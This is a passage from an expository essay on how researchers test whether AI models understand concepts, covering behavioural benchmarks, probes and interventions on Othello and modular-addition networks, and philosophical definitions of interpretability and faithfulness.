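The LessWrong post also objects that doubling the rates makes them look worse. Its author halves the rates for all three tasks and concludes that models got about 20 per cent of the generation and editing tasks wrong. But the paper doubled only the classification rate, so the true figure for those two tasks is 40 per cent. The complaint about clarity is fair, since few readers would guess that 0.55 means 28 per cent while 0.40 means 40 per cent.

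Some failures may have had little to do with the concepts. For game theory, the prompt sometimes required every number in a payoff table to be different. A model that repeats a number has failed to follow an instruction, but it may still understand Nash equilibria. The automatic procedure also can't distinguish a slip from a misunderstanding. Someone who adds up a bill wrongly and spots the error when checking it has contradicted themselves, but we wouldn't say they don't understand addition.

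The two automatic measures also rank the models differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of the worst scores for incoherence (0.61) and the best on the lower bound (0.36), while o3-mini had the best score for incoherence and a poor one on the lower bound (0.66). Across all nine models, the published scores have a correlation of about −0.5. Nine models are too few to establish a negative relationship, and the two procedures used different questions. But if both measured how badly models misunderstand concepts, the correlation should be positive, so these results show no convergent validity.

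Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the study on the leading models of 2026, so these rates can't be taken as facts about current systems. The study does give good evidence that, for the seven models it tested, a correct definition was a much weaker sign of ability than examiners might expect. It doesn't establish how much worse the models did than people who could give the same definitions.

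### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Another way to check whether a correct answer reflects understanding is to ask how the model got it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025) did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier variant of ARC, a well-known test of abstract reasoning on which AI models had already scored higher than humans.

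Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked three models to complete grid puzzles and state each rule in plain English. They then sorted the rules into ones that captured the intended idea, ones that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and ones that were wrong. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. The numbers were arbitrary labels, which the researchers used only because the models received the grids as text.

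OpenAI's o3 got 75.6 per cent of the grids right when it could run computer code, slightly more than people's 73 per cent. But about 27 per cent of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. The share was also about 27 per cent for Gemini, and about 19 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. About 19 per cent of the rules that people gave for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If people had used unintended rules in all of those cases, the human figure would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. People also saw pictures while the models saw numbers, and people might have used numerical shortcuts too if given numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this, but reply that others had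 used high scores on the numerical version to claim that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and that the models' rules undermine that claim.

When the models were given pictures, accuracy instead underestimated their grasp of the ideas. o3 got 29.2 per cent of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8 and 23.5 per cent. Gemini often recognised the change but couldn't draw the result.

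This method relies on people to classify the rules. When four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 84.8 per cent of the time. The method also assumes that the stated rule is related to how the model found the answer. The rule matched the grid in over 90 per cent of the cases the team examined, which supports this assumption, but a model could work out a grid in one way and then describe another rule that fits it. Over three attempts at the same puzzle, a model's rule stayed in the same category only about 55 per cent of the time. The overall percentages were stable, so they can describe a model's tendencies, but one attempt is poor evidence of how it handles a particular puzzle.

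An unintended rule can still be a good one. Any small set of examples fits more than one rule, and the "intended" rule is the one that people find natural. A biologist using a model to look for patterns in proteins might want a rule that people would never think of. An unintended rule counts against a model only if someone claims that the model shares human concepts, or if the rule fails in cases that matter.

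Changing something that shouldn't matter can reveal whether a rule will fail. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "#" and tested GPT-5.2. Its accuracy fell from 77.2 to 63.2 per cent in one run and from 80.8 to 67.1 in another. They suggest that the model had become too dependent on the usual digits. That is plausible, but a grid of unfamiliar symbols may also be harder for a model to read. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a better check, because it would break most shortcuts based on the size of the numbers but keep the format familiar.

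Asking for more answers per puzzle also helps. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten grids to complete. They tested only models with freely downloadable weights, and the best got about 63 per cent of the grids right. But every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

Slips may explain some of the models' failures to complete all ten grids. Someone who knows a rule perfectly but makes a slip on one grid in twenty would complete all ten correctly only 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 per cent, of the time. Without human scores on the same puzzles, we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from slips, so we can't conclude that the models understood fewer than a quarter of the rules. The team reviewed every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2 per cent in which the rule was inconsistent or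 the examples left it ambiguous.

### Watching how a model extrapolates

A model's behaviour outside its training data can reveal its assumptions, even if it can't state a rule in words. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied a model trained on taxi routes in New York. It nearly always gave valid directions, but the map the researchers reconstructed from them contained streets that don't exist. The model also handled detours badly, unlike a driver who knows the city.

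Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a more general method on planetary orbits. Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that orbits are ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to other things:

$$F = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here F is the force between two bodies, m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The model predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, and the researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned something like Newton's law.

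The researchers tested whether the model had organised its knowledge of orbits around masses, distances and velocities. If it had, it should have found force, a new quantity, easy to learn, because force depends only on the masses and the distance. They trained it further on the correct forces at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system's orbits, but its predictions for the other points were poor.

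They then trained the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched the model's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)), and three of the five didn't involve distance. The formulas are probably just the program's best fit to erratic predictions rather than theories of gravity the model had adopted, but they do show that its predictions followed no stable law.

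A test like this needs a check that success was possible. Vafa and colleagues ran the same procedure with a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and recovered Newton's law in all five samples. So the formula search works, and the forces supplied were enough for a system that already had the right quantities. The check doesn't show that a model could have inferred those quantities from positions alone.

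A planet's mass, for example, has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the force can't be worked out from the orbit. The researchers partly dealt with this by including two correct forces from each test system in the training data, which is enough to determine anything that stays constant within that system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, but still didn't recover the law.

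The form of the data may have caused some of the trouble. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model began with no information about which bins were adjacent. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave a model continuous coordinates, added noise during training so that small errors didn't build up, and limited its input to the two most recent positions. They could then recover the forces from the model's internal numbers almost perfectly.

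When Liu and colleagues let the model use 100 positions, its internal numbers matched the geometry of the ellipse better than they matched the forces, and its predictions of the orbit were more accurate. So a model that fails a test for Newton's law may still have learned something coherent, such as Kepler's ellipses. But Liu and colleagues examined their models' internals and didn't repeat the extrapolation test, so they haven't shown that their Newtonian model would apply its knowledge of force to a new task.

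Vafa and colleagues found another kind of partial knowledge in models trained on game records from Othello, a board game in which players place black and white tiles. The models chose a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time. When one of them was trained further to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The model had apparently learned little beyond what its original task required.

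However, their general score for extrapolation doesn't capture everything useful that a model learns. On Othello, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored no better after training on games than an untrained one. Yet after some further training, the transformer that had seen games identified which player had more tiles with 95.6 per cent accuracy, against 75.4 per cent for the one that had not.

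A smaller experiment with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that the wording of a question can limit what we can conclude from a failure. Each model received a list of a planet's positions and ten values of an unnamed "outcome", and had to predict the other 440. The outcome was the strength of the gravitational force, but the prompt didn't say so. Most of the predictions were poor, which shows that the models didn't recognise gravity from a column of numbers. The researchers would have needed a second version that named the quantity to find out whether the models could apply Newton's law.

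### Building a test

Suppose a company wants to tell customers that its model understands the cancellation clauses in their contracts. The model can already define a notice period. To test whether it can also apply the clauses, the company writes 100 cases, each with a clause and a customer's email. In one, the clause requires 30 days' notice, the customer writes on 3 May, and the question is whether the contract can end by 10 June. It can, because 10 June is 38 days after 3 May. The results in this example are invented.

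The company makes two new versions of every case. One changes the names and the product, which should not affect the answer. The other reverses the correct answer by changing the notice period, in the example from 30 days to 60. Contract administrators take the same test because their scores are needed to tell which mistakes a competent person would make.

| Invented results, per 100 cases | Model | People |
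|---|---|---|
| Original version right | 92 | 94 |
| Right after names and product change | 91 | 93 |
| Right after notice period changes | 58 | 91 |
| Right both before and after notice period changes | 53 | 87 |

The last row is the most useful because a model that ignored the notice period would give the same answer before and after the change, and so would get only one of each pair right. The company decided in advance that the model would fail if it scored more than 10 points below people on this row, and it scored 34 points below.

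Before concluding that the model doesn't understand the clauses, the company has to rule out problems with the test. It first checks for marking errors. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* mentions a benchmark that marked "5 dollars" wrong because the stored answer was "$5". The company finds no such errors. The model might also overlook the notice period in a long clause or be unable to count days, so for each of the 44 pairs in which it gave the same answer twice, the company asks it separately to quote the notice period and to count the days between the two dates. It does both correctly in 40 pairs.

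A person who can quote a 60-day notice period and count 38 days would rarely say that the customer had given enough notice. To find out why the model gives that answer, the company prompts it to include its rule with each answer. In 33 of the 40 cases, the stated rule is that a month's notice is enough. The model seems to be applying the most common notice period regardless of what the clause requires.

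The company can test this explanation with new clauses that require 7, 45 or 90 days. If the explanation is right, the model should make mistakes mainly where a 30-day rule would give the wrong answer. Until the company fixes the problem, it can say that the model explains notice periods well and usually handles 30-day clauses correctly. The company should warn customers not to rely on the model if their contracts require any other period.

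## Looking for understanding inside a model

Researchers can use new clauses to test whether the contract model applies a month's notice every time, but only for the notice periods they think to try. A model-based account of understanding suggests looking inside the network. Researchers would have to specify the internal structure that a system with understanding should have, then test whether the network has it and whether the network's answers depend on it.

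### Training a probe

When a neural network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. These numbers are unlabelled, so researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them.

Suppose the company wants to know whether its model's activations distinguish notice periods of more than 30 days from shorter ones. It runs 4,000 contract cases through the model and saves the activations from one layer each time. It labels every case "long" or "short", trains a probe on 3,000 of them and tests it on the rest. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

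$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score means "long". We can also think of w as a direction, with the score measuring how far the activations lie along it.

A probe might reach high accuracy by learning the distinction itself rather than detecting it in the network. If many training cases have a 45-day notice period, a flexible probe can detect the number 45 and memorise that it goes with "long", even if the network has only copied the number from the clause.

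*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed comparing the real task with a control task that has arbitrary labels. The company could list the 40 different notice periods in its cases and toss a coin to label each one. If the toss labels 45 days "short", every case with a 45-day period gets that label. The network can't have represented the results of coin tosses made after its training, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

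| Invented results | Real labels, % correct | Coin-toss labels, % correct | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 95 | 62 | 33 |
| Larger probe | 97 | 93 | 4 |

The larger probe is more accurate but gives weaker evidence, because it could have memorised nearly all the labels. The linear probe could not have done this, so the activations probably already separate long notice periods from short ones. The company could check this by leaving every example of some notice periods out of the probe's training, then testing the probe on them. A probe that had only memorised the label for 45 days would have no label stored for 50 days.

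Hewitt and Liang's own results had the same pattern. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the extra layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and hardly affected accuracy on the real task.

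Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe to memorise.

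That explanation means that the control score depends on the network as well as the probe, which is a weakness in the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirmed this by running control tasks on an untrained network, where accuracy fell substantially. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make an unnatural task, which a look-up table can solve as well as any probe. Real language is harder, since "walk" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how easily a probe can extract the property, based on the probe's accuracy and complexity. Control tasks remain in use, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). They are good for catching a probe that memorises, but a difference of a few points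 in selectivity between two layers is hard to interpret.

### Information that the network doesn't use

In most of the cases the contract model got wrong, it could still quote the notice period when the company asked, so a probe would probably find the period in its activations even though its answers didn't reflect it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. A probe can show that information is present, but to find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

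One way is to delete the information. "Amnesic probing" removes whatever part of the activations lies along the probe's direction:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), then h · w is 4 and ‖w‖² is 2, so we subtract 2 × (1, 1) and get (1, −1). The new activations score zero along w, so the probe can no longer predict their label. If the network then does worse at its task, it was probably using the information we removed.

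The company could also replace the information. It could take 100 cases in which the clause requires 30 days, the customer gives 38, and the model correctly says the contract can end, then push the activations along w, towards "long". A model that relied on this information should now say the contract can't end yet. Suppose the answer changes in 6 cases, and an equally large push in a random direction changes it in 5. These results would suggest that the notice period is present in the activations but hardly affects the answer.

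Neither test is conclusive. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may store the same information in several places, so deleting one copy may make no difference. Deletion can also damage something else, and a push can change the output by a route the network doesn't normally use.

### A board inside a network

The best-known search for an internal model used the board game Othello. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can flip several lines at once, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

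Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model learned to continue lists of squares such as "C4", without being given the board or the rules. Its preferred next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check that it hadn't memorised whole games, they trained another copy without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy chose an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time.

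They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much less than the 27 to 29 per cent on an untrained network. More flexible probes were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time. Hewitt and Liang's work gives us reason to distrust flexible probes, but these were wrong at least 25 per cent of the time on the untrained network, so they could not have worked out the board by themselves.

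The interventions were more important. Li and colleagues altered the model's activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then compared the model's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, whereas its choices from before the intervention would have averaged 2.68. It did just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59.

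Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The network tracked which discs belonged to the player about to move rather than which were black. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a direction representing "black" would have to reverse after every move. When they trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 errors on average. A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers looked for the wrong property.

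### What the Othello network understands

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could be read. In those cases, it can't have derived the moves from the complete board. But altering the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the moves as expected, so the network probably had more than one way of computing them.

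*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a 2024 analysis that supports this. Lin and colleagues found many local rules, such as one that updates particular squares only when a player moves to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network tracked how far the game had gone and favoured moves common at that stage.

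These findings barely weaken the claim that the network represents the board, which the interventions tested directly. They are a bigger problem for the claim that it understands the rules of Othello. A person can state the rule for flipping discs in a sentence and apply it anywhere on the board, whereas the network seems to combine many special cases.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar representations of the board. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence that such models learn the board's layout. The similarity makes it unlikely that the original result was a quirk of one type of network, but it could still come from a collection of local rules. The faulty boards that Vafa and colleagues recovered don't rule out a complete board in the activations, since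 further training may draw mainly on the parts of it that matter for choosing a move.

Beckmann and Queloz consider a more basic objection. A climate model has no variable for jet streams, but a suitable classifier could find them in its calculations. Nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams, so the objection is that finding a board in a network with a probe doesn't show that the network understands the board.

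They reply that linear probes can read the board, so the network has stored it in a simple form. They also found that the probe directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, roughly reproducing the grid. This arrangement is weak evidence, as they partly acknowledge. Li and colleagues saw a jumbled grid even in an untrained network, and nobody has shown that the trained network uses the arrangement.

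Changing the board state represented inside the Othello network changes the moves it predicts. This is the best reply to the objection, but it isn't a complete one, because shifting the jet stream in a climate model also changes the simulated weather. Anyone who credits the network with understanding on these grounds must either credit the climate model with a little as well or find some further difference between them.

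### From a table of sums to a rule

In another 2023 study, Neel Nanda and different colleagues examined a network that seemed to switch from using a look-up table to using a rule. Beckmann and Queloz treat this network as their main example of one that grasps a principle.

The task was addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps round to 13. There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible sums. The researchers trained a one-layer network on some of them and tested it on the others. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". It happened only when the training penalised large weights,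 which favours compact solutions over stored answers.

The researchers worked out what the network was computing. It represents each number as an angle, so that a becomes the fraction a/113 of a full turn. It then adds the angles for a and b with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

Going past a full turn brings the angle back round, so the network never has to subtract 113. Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly

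$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Each k is the speed of a separate circle, on which the angles turn k times as fast. The correct answer makes every cosine equal to 1. The network used five circles, because one doesn't separate the right answer clearly from its neighbours. Two circles, with speeds of 1 and 40 chosen for illustration, are enough to see how they help each other with 55 + 71:

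| Answer | Speed 1 | Speed 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.39 |
| 61 | −0.890 | 0.998 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.986 | 0.925 | 1.91 |

The slow circle barely distinguishes 13 from 14, and the fast one barely distinguishes 13 from 61, but together they distinguish 13 from 14 and 61. The answer 16 is still close to 13 on both circles, so more circles are useful.

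The researchers tracked the change during training by ablation, which means replacing part of a network's activations to see what difference it makes. They disabled the parts that carried out the trigonometry and measured how well the rest did by memory, then disabled the rest and measured how well the trigonometric parts did alone. The trigonometric method formed before accuracy on unseen sums jumped. The jump came as the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

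This is much like replacing LOOK-UP, the table of observed falls, with EQUATION, which calculates them. The network ended up with a compact procedure that gives the right answer for sums that were not in the training data, and the researchers could write the procedure down.

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes in a network's design or starting weights can lead it to learn a different algorithm from the same data. Instead of adding the angles, this "pizza" method takes the midpoint of the straight line between a and b on the circle. The midpoint lies in the direction of their average angle or directly opposite, and either is enough to identify the sum. When a and b are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is near the centre and the signal is weak, so the network needs other circles to compensate. Some networks used both methods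 at once.

This discovery is still consistent with a change from a table to a rule, since both methods are rules. But a network that has grokked modular addition has not necessarily found *the* principle behind it. Two networks can get identical scores while working differently, so a model-based account has to specify whether both understand modular addition or whether one method is better. Researchers also have to examine each network separately.

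Claims about understanding also need to specify carefully what is understood. A person who understands modular addition can immediately add hours on a 12-hour clock, but a network trained only on sums modulo 113 has learned nothing about that task. The evidence supports a claim about addition modulo 113, but a claim about modular addition in general needs more evidence.

### Three tiers of understanding

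Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts connect. They distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a language model connects.

The lowest level is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different appearances of the same thing. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied a sparse autoencoder to the model Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features, which people can try to name. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." This shows that the feature can affect what the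 model writes, but such an extreme setting is weak evidence of what the feature does in an ordinary conversation.

At the next tier, "state-of-the-world" understanding, a model connects concepts into facts. It might link its feature for the bridge to one for San Francisco, or track a changing situation, as the Othello network did. The Othello network is much better evidence of understanding, because a stored link between a bridge and a city is still an entry in a table, even though the model can look it up from many different descriptions.

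The highest tier is principled understanding, in which a model connects many facts through one rule. The main evidence comes from a network that performs modular addition and is far smaller than any chatbot. Larger models add less tidily. When Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated the total at roughly 92 while others worked out the final digit, and together they produced 95. This method is more than a table of memorised sums, but it doesn't reduce to a single rule.

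Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, and the mix limits what their own evidence can support. Researchers have found a circuit, a group of components that work together, that correctly handles the logical form of arguments such as "All A are B, all B are C, so some A are C". Yet models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, because other mechanisms respond to the content and outweigh the circuit. Finding the circuit therefore doesn't establish whether it determined a particular answer. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models have some real forms of understanding, but that we can't trust them as we would a person who relied on a few general principles.

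Nobody seems to have published a direct reply. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* makes a related objection. It argues that methods that match features or circuits to everyday psychological categories are too fragile to rely on alone, and that researchers should combine them with demanding tests of behaviour in many settings. For example, anyone who knew only about the circuit for logical form would overestimate how well the model reasons.

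### Whether an internal structure can define understanding

Researchers took the Othello network's internal representation of the board seriously because altering it changed the network's moves. Chen and colleagues note that one common definition of a "world model" requires a representation to affect behaviour, and they ask whether this implicitly introduces an ability-based account of understanding. To some extent it does, since the pupil who keeps misapplying Newton's law doesn't understand it, whatever their brain encodes.

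Internal evidence need not always give way to behaviour, just as thermometers did not always have to give way to touch. In the modular addition case, a researcher who looked only at the test score would have concluded, for part of the training, that the network had merely memorised its sums. Ablation could have revealed that a general method was already forming, and the later scores would have confirmed this. But the reason to trust the internal evidence would have been that it predicted behaviour.

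Block's look-up machine separates the two views. Knowing about its table helps us predict when it will fail, unless the table covers everything anyone will ever say to it, in which case it never fails. Someone who still denies that the machine understands is treating internal structure as part of understanding, while someone who sees no remaining reason to deny it cared about structure only as a guide to behaviour. Experiments on networks can't settle which of them is right, because both would expect the same results from every intervention.

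## Defining interpretability and testing it with people

When researchers say that a model understands something, they describe a relation between a system and its target. In interpretability, the model is the target, and a person has to understand it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a person can understand. Those terms depend on who the person is, what they want to know about the model, and why.

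*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a case where people had good reason to want to know how a model made its predictions. The model predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Fewer of them had died because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment most urgently would have given people with asthma the lowest priority. Held-out test data wouldn't have exposed the problem, because it contained the same pattern, but a doctor who saw the rule would probably have objected at once.

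Doshi-Velez and Kim think that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. In this case, the stated task was to predict deaths, and it left out that the predictions would change the treatment. People don't need explanations from a machine that sorts letters by postcode, because its mistakes do little harm. They also don't need them from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, because engineers have studied the problem well enough to trust the system's decisions.

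### Several things called interpretability

Lipton argues that people use the word "interpretability" for several distinct ideas. Three of them concern transparency, or how the model works. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure well enough to know, for example, that it will converge to a single solution. Post-hoc explanations, by contrast, can be useful without showing how the model works. For example, a diagnostic system might support its diagnosis by showing similar past cases.

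A model can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a bank scores loan applications by multiplying each of five facts about the applicant by a weight and adding up the results. A clerk can do this by hand, and each weight shows how much its fact counts. If the bank adds 2,000 more facts, nobody can do the sum in a reasonable time, so the model is no longer simulatable. But each weight still has a meaning, and mathematicians can still analyse the training procedure.

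Simulatability can mean that a person can work through a single prediction, or that they can understand the whole model. A decision tree that asks each applicant ten yes-or-no questions can contain 1,023 questions in total, because the next question depends on the previous answers. A clerk could take one application through the tree in a minute without knowing what the other 1,013 questions do.

Decomposability can also mislead. Lipton mentions that a model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether its inputs include old age and immune disorders. Anyone who read the weight as the vaccine's effect could get that effect backwards.

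People want interpretability for different purposes too. If they want it to trust a model, and trust only means confidence in its accuracy, a good record of predictions should be enough. But someone may believe a police force's crime forecasts are accurate and still worry that they reproduce racial bias in past policing. Ten years after Lipton's paper, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still classifies models by his three kinds of transparency and calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

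### Whether interpretability is the right goal

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that researchers are wrong to concentrate on interpretability. Defining an interpretable model as an understandable one doesn't help much, because nobody has made clear what it is to understand an algorithm. People also mostly want interpretability as a means to something else, such as preventing discrimination, and there may be other ways to achieve that. For example, a bank could test for sex discrimination without knowing how its model works, by sending it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the decisions.

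Krishnan also distinguishes the cause of an output from its justification. Pedeferri (2021), who summarised the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, repeats its comparison with a person who, when asked the reason for an answer, describes which neurons were firing. The description might be true, but it wouldn't be a reason. Grote takes a similarly practical view of medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treating opacity as a problem to the extent that it may stop a model from working in new settings or doctors from making good decisions with it.

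This is good advice when people can state their goal and test for it directly, but it is less useful when they don't know what to test for. For example, a hospital could check the pneumonia model for accuracy and for bias against women without learning how the model handles asthma.

An explanation can also be part of the goal. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, considers a bank that tells a rejected applicant that their income was too low. If the bank owes the applicant a reason, their income must have driven the decision, and they must be able to understand this. A fairer or more accurate model wouldn't meet that obligation. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept, but her argument shows that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say what the interpretability is for.

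### Definitions based on understanding

Fleisher defines a model as interpretable for a stakeholder if that stakeholder can understand it to a sufficient degree. On the account of understanding that Fleisher adopts, a person understands something if they accept an explanation of it and can use the causal information it contains. An applicant who understands the bank's decision should therefore be able to say what would probably have happened if they had earned more, and researchers can test whether they can.

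In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the philosopher Andrés Páez had already proposed starting from understanding. Páez complains that many AI researchers build explanations for themselves instead of for the doctors and parole officers who will use them. Páez also rejects the factivist view that everything in an explanation must be true.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, separate explaining from understanding. If a network classifies an image of breast tissue, a full list of its weights and the image's pixel values explains the result in one traditional philosophical sense, because the result follows from that list. No radiologist could make sense of the list, but Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher hold that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, not less of an explanation. Interpreting an explanation means deriving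 a more understandable one from it, for example by restricting it to one patient, or by finding out that an unexplained variable *v* stands for "radiologically white tissue" and substituting those words.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez objects that a list of weights is nothing like a scientific law, because it describes one particular network. This is a fair objection to how Erasmus and colleagues use one theory of explanation. Páez's other main objection is that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, partly because many different weights would predict equally well. This objection is weaker, because anyone who has the network's files can read the weights it actually uses, as researchers did with the network that adds modulo 113. Someone who reads the weights may not be able to make sense of them, but Erasmus and colleagues already accept that.

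For measurement, the most useful part of their account is the distinction between two ways an explanation can fail. It may be wrong about the model, or right but too complicated for the person who needs it. Páez would instead judge understanding by how successfully a person uses the system. This is easier to score, but a nurse might use a model successfully just by learning that it is unreliable for children, without knowing why.

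### Why there is no single scale

In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) looked for a precise definition of interpretability in models that most researchers already call interpretable, where it should be easiest to find. Räz considered only whether people can grasp what output a model gives for each input, and left aside how training produced the model and whether its predictions are true. Räz found that even this narrow kind of interpretability varies along four dimensions. It generally falls as a model has more inputs, as the model gets larger, as the effect of a single input follows a more complicated curve, and as the effects of inputs depend more on one another.

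The dimensions can conflict. In the bank's weighted sum, an extra £1,000 of income raises everyone's score by the same amount. In a decision tree, it might matter only for applicants who have no savings and have changed jobs recently. A small tree is still easy to read, because its interactions are simple yes-or-no questions, so interpretability doesn't simply fall as inputs interact more. People understand the sum through its formula and the tree by following its branches, and Räz found no principled way to put the two on one scale.

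Räz doesn't conclude that interpretability is ill-defined. Mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods, but they can check whether each proof works. Similarly, we can say exactly what a person grasps about a weighted sum or a small decision tree. This seems right, and it means that a claim such as "our model is 30 per cent more interpretable" has no clear meaning until someone specifies the kind of model and what a person is supposed to grasp about it.

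Räz's dimensions describe the model, whereas Fleisher's definition also depends on the person. A decision tree with seven questions may be clear to a loan officer and useless to an applicant who has never heard of a debt ratio, so researchers can't tell from the number of questions whether a particular person will understand it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be clear and still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing a person finds the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the bank's model rejected an application mainly because of the applicant's postcode. The explanation "Your income is too low" would be plausible but unfaithful. A printout of every weight in the model would be faithful, but few applicants would find it convincing.

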